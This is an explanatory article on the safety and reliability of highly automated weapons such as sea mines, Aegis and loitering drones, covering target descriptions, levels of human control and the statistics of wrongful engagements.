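# Safety and reliability problems of highly automated weapons such as drones, Aegis and sea mines

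## What highly automated weapons are and how drones, Aegis and sea mines work

A highly automated weapon carries out long or complex parts of its mission by fixed rules that people wrote beforehand. Sea mines, which navies have laid for well over a century, are the simplest example. The air-defence systems of modern warships are far more elaborate, and the best known is the American system Aegis. Many military drones are also highly automated. These machines differ greatly, but each has to act at moments when nobody is giving it instructions. A mine may still be active months after the crew that laid it has left. Aegis has to defend against anti-ship missiles that can arrive before the ship's officers have agreed on a response, and a drone's radio link may be slow, jammed or gone.

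At such moments the weapon identifies targets by its target description, a set of measurable parameters such as speed, radar signal or magnetic field. Sometimes the description fits something that the people who activated the weapon did not intend to attack, and an attack on it is called a wrongful engagement.

All of these weapons follow the same basic cycle, which *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides into sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors collect data, software or a circuit compares the data with stored patterns or limits, and a control system responds to a match with a movement, a launch or an explosion. By April 2017, the survey's dataset contained 381 armed and unarmed military systems with some autonomous function.

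### Sea mines

A sea mine is an explosive charge in a watertight case with a sensor and a firing circuit. Ships, submarines or aircraft lay mines, which then lie on the seabed or float at the end of an anchored cable. Contact mines fire when a hull strikes them. Influence mines detect a passing ship without contact by measuring the disturbances it causes, known as its signature. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving hull lowers the water pressure underneath.

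The decision step is very short. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the landmine as an example of the crudest class of control system, which consists only of "if–then" rules. The landmine detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilogrammes. An influence mine follows a longer rule of the same form. A typical mine might add one to a counter if the magnetic field changes by more than X within T seconds and the noise exceeds Y during that time, then detonate when the counter reaches N. The counter lets the first few ships pass, so that a single minesweeper cannot clear the channel by sailing down it. Many mines also have a delay that keeps them inactive for some time after laying.

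Once a mine is laid, no person takes part in triggering it. The batteries that power an influence sensor can last months or years, and the rule for detonation stays as the designers and the laying crew set it. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that control systems of this class work only where the sensors can observe everything that matters, but a mine has no sensor for a ship's flag or for the people on board.

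### Aegis

The US Navy began the work that led to Aegis in the 1960s, when Soviet anti-ship missiles had advanced faster than its defences. A warship of that time typically had two to four radars for tracking and targeting, which limited how many attackers it could deal with at once. The Navy put a first model of Aegis on a test ship in 1973. By 2022 six navies had deployed it on 110 ships.

Aegis links radar, computers and missiles into one chain. The radar on most Aegis ships, the SPY-1, steers its beams electronically, so it can search the sky, follow well over 100 objects at ranges beyond 190 kilometres and guide missiles at the same time. It sends its tracks to computers that the Navy calls command and decision. These combine the tracks with other information, such as replies to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that aircraft and ships use to show they are friendly.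 They then rank the threats and match weapons to them. Other computers calculate the intercept and launch a missile from cells in the deck. The main radar sends the missile course corrections in flight. For the last seconds, a smaller radar lights up the target, and the missile homes in on the reflection. Because each target needs the smaller radar only at the end, a ship with only a few of these radars can fight many attackers by staggering its shots. Some newer missiles have their own radar seeker. If an attacker gets past the missiles, the ship can use Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar.

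Militaries automate the chain because there is little time to respond. A missile that skims the waves stays below the radar horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 83 seconds, and a supersonic missile at 700 metres per second needs about 36. In that time, the missile must be detected and identified, the order to fire given, and the interceptor flown to its target. The crew can order each launch itself or switch on engagement rules under which the system fires without a further order. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, militaries intend defences of this type to fire by themselves only when people would have too little time to respond. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, cites an estimate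 that 89 countries use automatic air defences.

### Drones

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board, and the word covers weapons that work in nearly opposite ways.

With a remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, the crew sits in a ground station, sometimes on another continent, and works through a satellite link. The flying is highly automated, with an autopilot that holds height and course and can fly a planned route, but the crew watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. If the radio connection between the drone and its operator fails, which is called lost link, the aircraft has to follow whatever instructions it already holds.

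A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives into its target, destroying itself. Some models wait for an operator to point out a target. Others search for one themselves, and the standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on the transmissions of air-defence radars. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) says the Harpy can loiter for up to two and a half hours and falls awkwardly between the usual categories, because its users normally program in specific, finite objectives but what it will meet while circling is not fixed in advance. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no offensive type of weapon other than loitering munitions that could find and attack targets by itself. People still set the search time, the area and the category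 of target before launch.

| Weapon | Time in operation | Distance from the operator | Who selects the target | Can people recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Hours, about a day for large models | Up to thousands of kilometres | The crew | Yes, while the link holds |
| Searching loitering munition (Harpy) | Up to two and a half hours | Far out of sight | The weapon, within a category that people set before launch | Only if the model has a working radio link |
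| Aegis | Weeks or months at sea; automatic firing for as long as the crew allows it | None: the crew is on board | The crew, or the system under rules that the crew switched on | The crew can halt it at any time before launch |
| Sea mine | Months to years | No operator after laying | The mine, by its fixed target description | Usually not; someone has to find or sweep it |

Aegis, the most sophisticated weapon in the table, has people beside it while sea mines, the crudest, have nobody, which is roughly the reverse of what the phrase "killer robot" suggests.

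### How much a person decides

Militaries and their critics usually sort weapons by what a person still does at the moment of attack. The common labels are human "in the loop" (a person approves each attack), "on the loop" (a person supervises the weapon) and "out of the loop" (the weapon operates unsupervised).

When a human must approve each attack, the weapon strikes only what a person has selected, though the person need not steer it all the way. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on the subject, includes a "fire and forget" missile in this category if the crew launches it so that the chosen target is very probably the only one its seeker will find. The person may also choose a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class or a type, such as one model of tank. Someone who launches a missile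 at a ship on the horizon has therefore selected a target, while someone who lays a mine for "large steel ships" has selected only a class. The same test divides loitering munitions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, the American definition of autonomous weapons excludes those that wait for the right moment to hit a target a person has already designated.

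In supervised operation, the weapon acts unless a human stops it. Aegis works this way when automatic firing is switched on. The Department of Defense asks that operators of such a weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. Whether they can do that in 83 seconds, or 36, depends more on the operators than on the weapon.

A weapon operates unsupervised when nobody can intervene. Every ordinary sea mine operates this way once it arms itself.

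These levels of human control are settings more than types of weapon. An Aegis crew can approve each launch, then switch to supervised operation, and a drone can go from human piloting to no supervision if its link drops. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that switch between levels.

### Automated, autonomous and learning-based

These words are clearer when treated as answers to different questions, although people often use them as levels on a single scale with artificial intelligence at the top.

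A highly automated weapon carries out a long or complex part of its mission by following rules people wrote. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is learning-based if a model trained on data recognises the targets or chooses the action. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes such training as fitting a statistical model to large amounts of input data so that it gives useful output on new data. Engineers do not write the resulting rule themselves.

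The sea mine shows why autonomy, automation and AI should be treated as separate questions. It is autonomous because it selects and attacks targets without further human action, and automated because it follows a simple rule. It contains no AI, and the oldest contact mines contain no computer. A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, may use a trained model to draw boxes around vehicles on the operator's screen while the operator makes every decision to fire. That drone uses machine learning but is not autonomous. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, wrote in November 2026 that not all military drones are autonomous weapons and not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

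A weapon can combine human control with automated targeting, which makes it hard to classify under any of the headings above. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026. According to a New York Times investigation described in the article, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and AI on board then selected the specific target, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks. The wreckage held a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition.

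### The dispute over the word "autonomous"

The Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both define autonomous weapons by function. The Department calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Committee's definition covers weapons that can select targets (search for, detect, identify or track them) and attack them without human intervention. Read literally, both definitions include sea mines.

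Britain's Ministry of Defence long required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", with individual actions that might not be predictable. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, from Air University, the US Air Force's college system, objects that this seems to describe a machine close to general intelligence, which no state is likely to want as a weapon. Under the British definition, neither a mine nor Phalanx, which Britain itself operates, is autonomous. A government could therefore renounce autonomous weapons, so defined, without giving anything up. The more recent definition from Britain's defence laboratory, which the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology quotes, no longer requires understanding but ties autonomy to AI, so it still excludes mines.

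There are reasonable arguments for separating automated weapons from autonomous ones. A word that covers both a Victorian contact mine and a drone with a trained vision system may be too broad to be useful in regulation. Engineers also find it useful to distinguish a machine whose output anyone can predict from its rules from one that chooses among courses of action. UNIDIR draws that line for systems in general, though it falls back on the functional definition for weapons. But Boulanin and Verbruggen report that experts contest the boundaries between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous", and have found it difficult in practice to measure which category a system belongs in. It is much easier to establish whether a person picked the target.

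Functional definitions have their own difficulty with the verb "select". The Department of Defense defines target selection as the identification of a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An influence mine that checks magnetism against noise and lets small boats pass does this crudely. The word hardly fits a contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it. The Department avoids the question by stating that its directive does not apply to mines, which have their own body of law.

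In a 2012 report cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board called trying to define levels of autonomy a waste of time and money, arguing that people supervise every system to some degree. It is hard to see how that holds for a mine. Boulanin and Verbruggen prefer to speak of autonomy in particular functions, such as navigation or targeting, rather than of autonomous weapons as a class.

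Formal agreement has moved towards defining these weapons by what they do. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the description that 128 countries accepted in September 2026: one or more weapons that can together detect, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. The legal blog EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether this was consensus without agreement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, had complained two months earlier that no one could agree on what the term means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for extending the term further, to cover the software that finds and assigns targets before any weapon moves.

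The functional definition is better for questions of safety. A mine's simplicity does not reduce the harm when it sinks a ship by mistake, and mines, like far more sophisticated weapons, operate without a person involved at the moment of attack.

### Failure, accident, reliability and safety

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. UNIDIR adopts this wording and defines accidents as a subset of failures that harm people nobody meant to harm, or that cause harm at an unintended time or place. For example, a mine that stops working because its battery is flat has failed without causing an accident.

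Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated time under stated conditions. A reliability figure is meaningless without both the time and the conditions. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month (an invented figure) that a working mine will stop working. Its reliability is then about 78% over one year (0.98^12) and about 30% over five.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable unintended harm. It seems closely related to reliability, and official documents sometimes combine the two. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, for example, call for testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" under the heading "Reliable".

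Safety and reliability are different properties of a sea mine. A mine that goes dead a week after laying is thoroughly unreliable, but ships can then pass it unharmed. Another mine works perfectly for two years, then detects a large steel hull with the right engine noise and sinks a ferry. Its sensor measured correctly and its circuit applied the rule as written, so an engineer testing components would record a success. The American definition of failure covers weapons that do not perform as intended "or" as designed. This mine just about qualifies, because it performed as designed but not as intended. If the commander knew about the ferry route and laid the mine there anyway, the sinking would raise legal questions and could no longer properly be called an accident.

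Better engineering can therefore make a weapon more dangerous to bystanders. Under the invented figure above, 30 mines in a field of 100 would still be live after five years. If the monthly chance of a mine going dead were halved, about 55 would still be live. If the war had ended in the first year, those extra mines would only endanger bystanders. Reliability is less at odds with safety in Aegis, because a failure to fire can kill the ship's own crew. The Department of Defense concedes this tension, saying that minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

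If a mine's specification required it to spare ferries, sinking one would be a failure of reliability as well as safety, but such a requirement may be difficult to write. Designers can define the mine's job only in quantities it can measure, and a ferry and a troopship may produce much the same readings on a magnetic sensor and a microphone.

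## How a short target description can pick out the wrong thing

A mine that cannot tell a ferry from a troopship has the same limitation as much more expensive weapons. They all compare measurements with a target description instead of recognising an enemy, because no sensor measures which side a ship is on.

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, compares sensor-triggered weapons with guns and plain bombs. Someone who fires a gun or drops a plain bomb chooses a place and a time, while someone who activates a sensor-triggered weapon chooses a kind of thing to strike, and the place and time depend on what the sensors detect. Designers therefore look for traits that the sensors can detect and that the intended targets usually have. Article 36 calls the resulting description "only an approximation of intent". A common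 kind of anti-personnel landmine, for example, explodes under any weight above 10 kilogrammes. Its designers had soldiers in mind, but the description also covers farmers, children, goats and cars. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilogrammes excludes most people on foot, but a school bus will set it off just as a tank will.

### Doctrine on Aegis ships

Aegis uses longer target descriptions than a mine or a Harpy, in rules that the US Navy calls doctrine, and its crews write many of them. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes doctrine as a set of if–then statements about each track, meaning each object the radar follows. The statements can test where the object is (range, bearing and altitude) and how it moves (course, speed, whether it is approaching and how near it will pass). They can also test whether it is in the air,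 on the surface or under water, what identity it has been given so far, and how it answers IFF. An invented example is "if an object is in the air, heading for the ship, lower than X metres and faster than Y metres per second, and gives no friendly IFF reply, treat it as an anti-ship missile."

Doctrine also sets how much Aegis may do without the crew. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes four settings. In manual, the crew targets each track. In Semi-Auto, Aegis works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person must still act before a missile launches. Auto-Special is the only setting in which Aegis fires at whatever meets the parameters unless a person stops it. Crews can mix the settings, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time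 to respond.

A board of officers and senior sailors starts drafting the doctrine statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf may need different rules from one in the western Pacific because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. On arrival, the crew uses a keyed switch to disable the launchers and tests the doctrine against local traffic to see whether anything harmless would trigger it. Only the captain, or an officer with the captain's written authority, may activate doctrine. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active.

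Scharre contrasts Aegis with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system as it was in 2003. An Aegis captain can at least correct a target description that doesn't suit the local traffic well, whereas Patriot crews had a handful of modes with rules written years earlier.

### Magnetism, noise and pressure

An influence mine holds only a short description of its target, and each item in it measures something other than what the minelayer cares about. Well away from a hull, the magnetic disturbance it causes falls roughly with the cube of the distance. A ship passing at 40 metres therefore gives only about an eighth of the reading it would give at 20, and a small steel vessel close by can match a much larger one farther off. Noise varies with a ship's machinery, speed and state of repair. The drop in water pressure depends on the hull's size and speed and the depth of the water.

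Navies use electric coils to reduce the magnetic signature of their warships, but few merchant ships have them. A freighter may therefore fit a target description based only on magnetism better than a destroyer of similar size.

A mine that requires several signals at once will react to fewer vessels, and some underwater weapons respond to the sound of a particular class of ship. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a merchant ship is less likely to trigger a weapon that responds to the signature of one type of military submarine.

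### Harpy's search for radars

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a working paper on the law of targeting, describes how the Harpy searches for targets, based on its manufacturer's account. Before launch, the operator programs in a search area but does not need to know where any radar is. The weapon flies there, circles and searches for radar transmissions, comparing each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives at the transmitter if a signal matches closely enough, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

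By then, people have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets as a class, put particular signals in the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon searches and applies this test to whatever it finds.

Harpy's target description is short but unusually good. Sari points out that the weapon confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, the hostile transmission. Other descriptions rely on less direct features. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that recognition software often identified tanks by shape and height, which stay the same after the crew abandons the tank.

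### Four hard cases

If a merchant ship's signature resembles a warship's closely enough to fall within an influence mine's limits, the mine will detonate, because it makes no further check. A Harpy is unlikely to react to the same ship, since merchant ships carry navigation radars and have no reason to carry the air-defence radars it targets. On an Aegis ship, a freighter's radar track may look much like a naval supply ship's, but both move slowly, so the crew usually has time to call the ship by radio or look at it through binoculars.

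Judging a friendly aircraft by rule is more dangerous when its IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment has failed. A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Without a reply, the judgement depends on speed, height and course, and a friendly jet returning low and fast can resemble an attacker on all three. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Scharre connects the loss with a problem already seen in testing, in which Patriot misclassified aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Even working IFF equipment does not guarantee safety. The Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 was transmitting correctly.

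Harpy can also pick out the wrong target when both sides operate the same radar, because a matching signal does not show who owns the transmitter. Russia and Ukraine, for instance, both use the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. Friendly radars are safe only if they are outside the search area or switched off.

A different problem arises when the Harpy correctly identifies an enemy radar, but the radar is beside a hospital. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a radar signal contains no information about nearby buildings. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing recognition systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target, and matching the signal more closely to the radar library would not change that.

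A warship that has surrendered still has the same hull, engines and weight, so a mine will still sink it. Aegis doctrine has no parameter for surrender either, but the crew can hear a radio message or see a flag and hold fire. A Harpy would correctly break off its attack if the surrendering ship happened to switch off its radar, but a crew that meant to keep fighting might switch off its radar too.

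### Facts that no parameter expresses

Designers could add some of the missing parameters. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, that could detect arms held high as a sign of surrender. But people surrender in other ways, and even familiar signals are ambiguous. The ICRC notes that some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others take it as a request to talk.

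Article 36 examines a more general proposal, in which a weapon attacks anything that fits description X unless it also detects Y nearby, such as an ambulance. The description of Y has the same faults as the description of X. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and dirt or darkness may hide their markings. The rule also reverses the presumption in the law of war that people should treat an object as civilian when in doubt, because the weapon would spare only civilians who displayed the right sign. Article 36 is more favourable to a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because there are fewer objects to confuse at sea and radar can measure the aircraft's path.

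Other facts have no pattern that a sensor can measure. A hotel is a military objective while troops are staying in it, if attacking it offers a definite military advantage, but it may look the same the day after they leave. A bridge may be a military objective because enemy forces plan to cross it soon. Sensors also cannot measure whether destroying an object would still bring a military advantage, or whether the war has ended.

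The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, military radars and tanks. This would rule out the hotel and the bridge, but not the surrendered warship or the radar beside the hospital, which are both military by nature.

### Three sources of identification error

A weapon can pick out the wrong thing because its measurement is wrong, because it matches a correct measurement to a poor description, or because a description that was once good is now out of date. These errors are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies.

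The most familiar cause of such mistakes is wrong measurement. Montgomery explains that turbulent air and reflections from a coastline can make a ship's radar register objects that do not exist or miss real ones. The error rate of the main Aegis radar is secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that target recognition software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background but made significantly more false detections in bad weather or clutter. Better sensors and repeated checks can reduce these errors.

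A weapon with accurate sensors can still attack the wrong thing if its target description is poor. Suppose a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines and its commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles. It may detect engines and measure their temperatures correctly, yet civilian lorries also match the description. Article 36 warns against testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles, because it would pass and the commander might never learn what else it attacks. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape.

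A failed identification friend or foe (IFF) set can lead to two kinds of error. If the aircraft replies but the receiver garbles the answer, the measurement is wrong. If the aircraft sends nothing, the receiver correctly records silence, and the error comes from a rule that gives silence too much weight.

Even a good description can go out of date between activation and attack. A civilian vehicle carrying soldiers to the front can be a lawful target during that journey, but not after it returns to civilian use. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. The weapon may add to the delay by loitering. CEPA, a think tank, says the Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, presumably referring to a later version than the one that can loiter for two and a half hours.

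A ship can move after a missile is launched at it. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes an American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew towards a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so by then it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. Another ship in the circle might match the missile's target description just as well. A sharper radar might only find the wrong ship sooner, but more recent information or a way to call off the attack would help.

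### Are more parameters better?

A good reason to keep the list short is that people can inspect it. Five yes-or-no tests produce 32 combinations of answers, which an officer could check one by one, while twenty tests produce more than a million. CEPA argues that weapons with fixed rules behave predictably, including the Harpy, which cannot change its area, its frequency range or its rules. Scharre argues that adding rules lets a system handle more situations but makes it harder for users to understand. Montgomery found this problem among Aegis operators, who were reluctant to let the system fire by itself partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted.

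But predictability here means only that someone who knows the sensor readings can work out how the weapon will respond. The person who lays a mine does not know which ships will come. CEPA concedes that the Harpy could still cause collateral damage.

Short target descriptions leave out context that determines whether an attack is acceptable. Longer descriptions can exclude some wrong targets, but Article 36 notes that a very narrow one may also miss intended targets whose sensor readings differ slightly from those expected. A navy that tightened its mine's magnetic and acoustic limits might spare more freighters but also let more warships through. An Aegis crew can die if the system fails to recognize an incoming missile, so there is pressure to keep some descriptions broad.

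Defenders of these weapons reply that operators supply the context by choosing where and when to activate them. The best example comes from Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who describes CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from the Cold War that held a homing torpedo. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for hostile submarines. Friendly and allied submarines would have known where the minefields were and avoided them, and Work says there were no civilian objects underwater where the mine operated. He judges that the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low. That seems mostly right, although a neutral country's Soviet-built submarine might have matched the target description and would not have been warned about the minefields.

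On land, an international agreement on certain mines uses the same approach by requiring troops to fence and monitor the minefield to keep civilians out. Article 36 points out that this protection fails if the fence decays or the guards have to flee while the mines still work.

Operators also misidentify targets. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and human operators had made most of those mistakes. This is a good argument for better information, and perhaps for some automation. It also gives us less reason to trust that an operator will judge the context correctly before launch.

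In the 1990s, the United States began developing LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon designed to hunt missile launchers. It could fly about 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. Tests succeeded, but Work reports that the Department of Defense never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link would have let an operator send the weapon updated information about the context, but it would have cost more and created new weaknesses.

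Lawyers disagree about how much of the legal assessment an operator can complete before activating a weapon. The ICRC holds that users must assess every possible strike before activation, whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and period of operation. Sari argues that they cannot complete the assessment then, because the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object under attack, and nobody can weigh the harm to civilians around it before knowing which object that is. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a related dispute over whether a "specific military objective" can mean a whole class of targets.

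Operators can best supply the context a weapon lacks where the surroundings are simple and change slowly. An operator who sends a Harpy against an isolated desert battery, using a recent map of the area, has supplied most of that context. In a city where the enemy keeps moving its radars, the operator would have to know what is next to every place a radar might transmit from.

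## How long watches and wide areas increase the number of errors

A weapon with a poor target description can wrongly engage something harmless that fits the description. The number of chances it has to do so, called its exposure, depends on how long the weapon is active, how much land or sea it covers and how busy the area is. A mine that lies in a busy strait for six months therefore carries a much higher risk than an identical mine that lies in an empty bay for a week.

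### Damage before anyone can step in

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines "damage potential" as the harm that a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. Like the Department of Defense, Scharre counts departures from the operator's intent as failures, even if no part has broken.

Damage potential depends partly on the hazard of the task, which includes the surroundings as well as the warhead. A self-driving car, for instance, is far more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. Damage potential also depends on how long a failure goes uncorrected. A weapon that attacks quickly, carries a lot of ammunition or can travel a long way will do more harm in the same time.

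Usually nobody can correct a guided missile during a 30-second flight, but it has little time to find a wrong target and can hit only one. An Aegis ship with automatic firing switched on is more hazardous, because it carries many missiles and may launch several before the crew realises that something is wrong. The crew is on board, though, and can then stop it quickly. A mine has a single charge, but nobody can correct it, and nobody may know that it needs correcting until a ship sinks. An error may go uncorrected for as long as the mine's battery lasts.

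Scharre also compares several anti-radar weapons, assuming that they all have the same sensor and targeting software. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar. If the software mistakes a friendly radar for a hostile one, the missile will hit that radar only if it is in view during those few minutes. A Harpy with the same fault can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long, though it can still destroy only one radar. After a mistaken strike, the operator can stop launching Harpys but may not be able to recall those already in the air.

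Scharre then imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and stays airborne for 8 to 24 hours. If a person had to approve each target, a fault would do about as much damage as it would in a HARM. Without that approval, the drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, but because this drone can return, commanders might send it to patrol during a crisis, among ships and aircraft that nobody has yet decided to attack.

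### The arithmetic of exposure

Let p be the probability that a weapon wrongly attacks a harmless object in any one encounter, and n the number of such encounters. The weapon spares each object with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the next, it spares all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one wrongful engagement is therefore

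1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of wrongful engagements is n × p.

Suppose that a weapon monitors a shipping lane, that p is 0.0001 (1 in 10,000), and that 50 harmless vessels pass each day. These numbers and everything in the table are hypothetical.

| Time active | Harmless encounters | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
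| 30 days | 1,500 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 90 days | 4,500 | 36% | 0.45 |
| 180 days | 9,000 | 59% | 0.9 |
| 180 days, 20 weapons | 180,000 | Almost certain | 18 |

Scharre warns that a risk of 1 in 10,000 could mean hundreds of attacks on friendly forces over millions of encounters, but sounds safe to people who seldom work with small probabilities. An officer told that the weapon spares 99.99% of harmless ships might well approve it. Confirming so low a rate by testing would take tens of thousands of trials.

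The figure of 18 applies if each weapon can fire repeatedly and nobody intervenes. Twenty mines would do less damage because each explodes only once. With a 59% chance each of hitting a harmless ship, they would hit about 12 on average.

Correction makes a much bigger difference. The 20 weapons together meet 1,000 harmless ships a day, so the first error comes after about ten days on average. Correction can't prevent that error, but if the users notice it and switch off all 20 weapons within a day, they can expect about 0.1 further errors, for a total of roughly 1.1 instead of 18.

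### When real targets are rare

Even with a low error rate per encounter, a large share of a weapon's attacks can be wrong. In another hypothetical case, a weapon meets 1,000 contacts, of which only 10 are targets. On average, it attacks 9.5 of the targets (95%) and 9.9 of the other 990 contacts (1%). About 51% of its attacks are therefore wrong, although it classifies 99% of contacts correctly.

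Detecting more of the real targets would hardly reduce the share of attacks that are wrong. Even if the weapon caught all 10, half of its attacks would still be wrong. To bring that share down to 5%, the designers would have to cut the false-attack rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. The same weapon would look excellent where half of the contacts were targets, because it would make 475 correct attacks and 5 wrong ones.

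In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in 30 days of war, and gave the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, it put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". Multiplying flights by units gives about 2.5 million, although no unit could have seen every flight.

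Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, the British Tornado and an American F/A-18. That is less than one error per million across 2.5 million possible observations, but Scharre points out that the two losses made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. Both calculations are correct, though a pilot might reasonably care more about the loss rate per flight, which was two aircraft in 41,000 flights.

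According to the Board, Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, an arrangement that would be needed against heavy missile attacks. It was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. A weapon's safety record in one theatre may therefore be a poor guide to its safety in another, even if the weapon stays the same.

### Errors that are not independent

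The formula treats encounters as independent, but a weapon with fixed rules tends to respond the same way each time it meets the same ship. A mine will detonate under a ferry whose signature lies well within its limits as soon as the ship counter allows, while a ferry whose signature lies well outside them can pass twice a day for years. That ferry's 360 passages in 180 days are closer to one trial than to 360. Chance mostly affects which vessels come and in what condition, so where the same few ships pass repeatedly, n should be closer to the number of different ships than to the number of passages.

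The Patriot figures have a similar problem. An aircraft whose IFF equipment has failed will not answer any battery it flies past, so 60 batteries do not give 60 independent chances to recognise it.

A single fault can also make many weapons fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Scharre stresses that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical copy, and that militaries should therefore consider the combined damage that all the copies in use at one time could do.

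Suppose now that the 20 hypothetical weapons in the shipping lane share software that has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that raises p to 0.001, and is otherwise flawless. The average p is still 0.0001, but over 180 days the weapons would make about 180 errors if the software has the flaw and none if it doesn't.

| 20 hypothetical weapons over 180 days | Independent errors | One possible shared flaw |
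|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful engagements | 18 | 18 |
| Chance of none at all | About 1 in 66 million | 90% |
| Chance of more than 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

For a given average p, linked errors lower the chance of having any accident but make the outcome much worse if one happens. They also make experience a poor guide to safety, because nine out of ten navies that used these weapons would see no accidents and might conclude that the weapons were perfectly safe.

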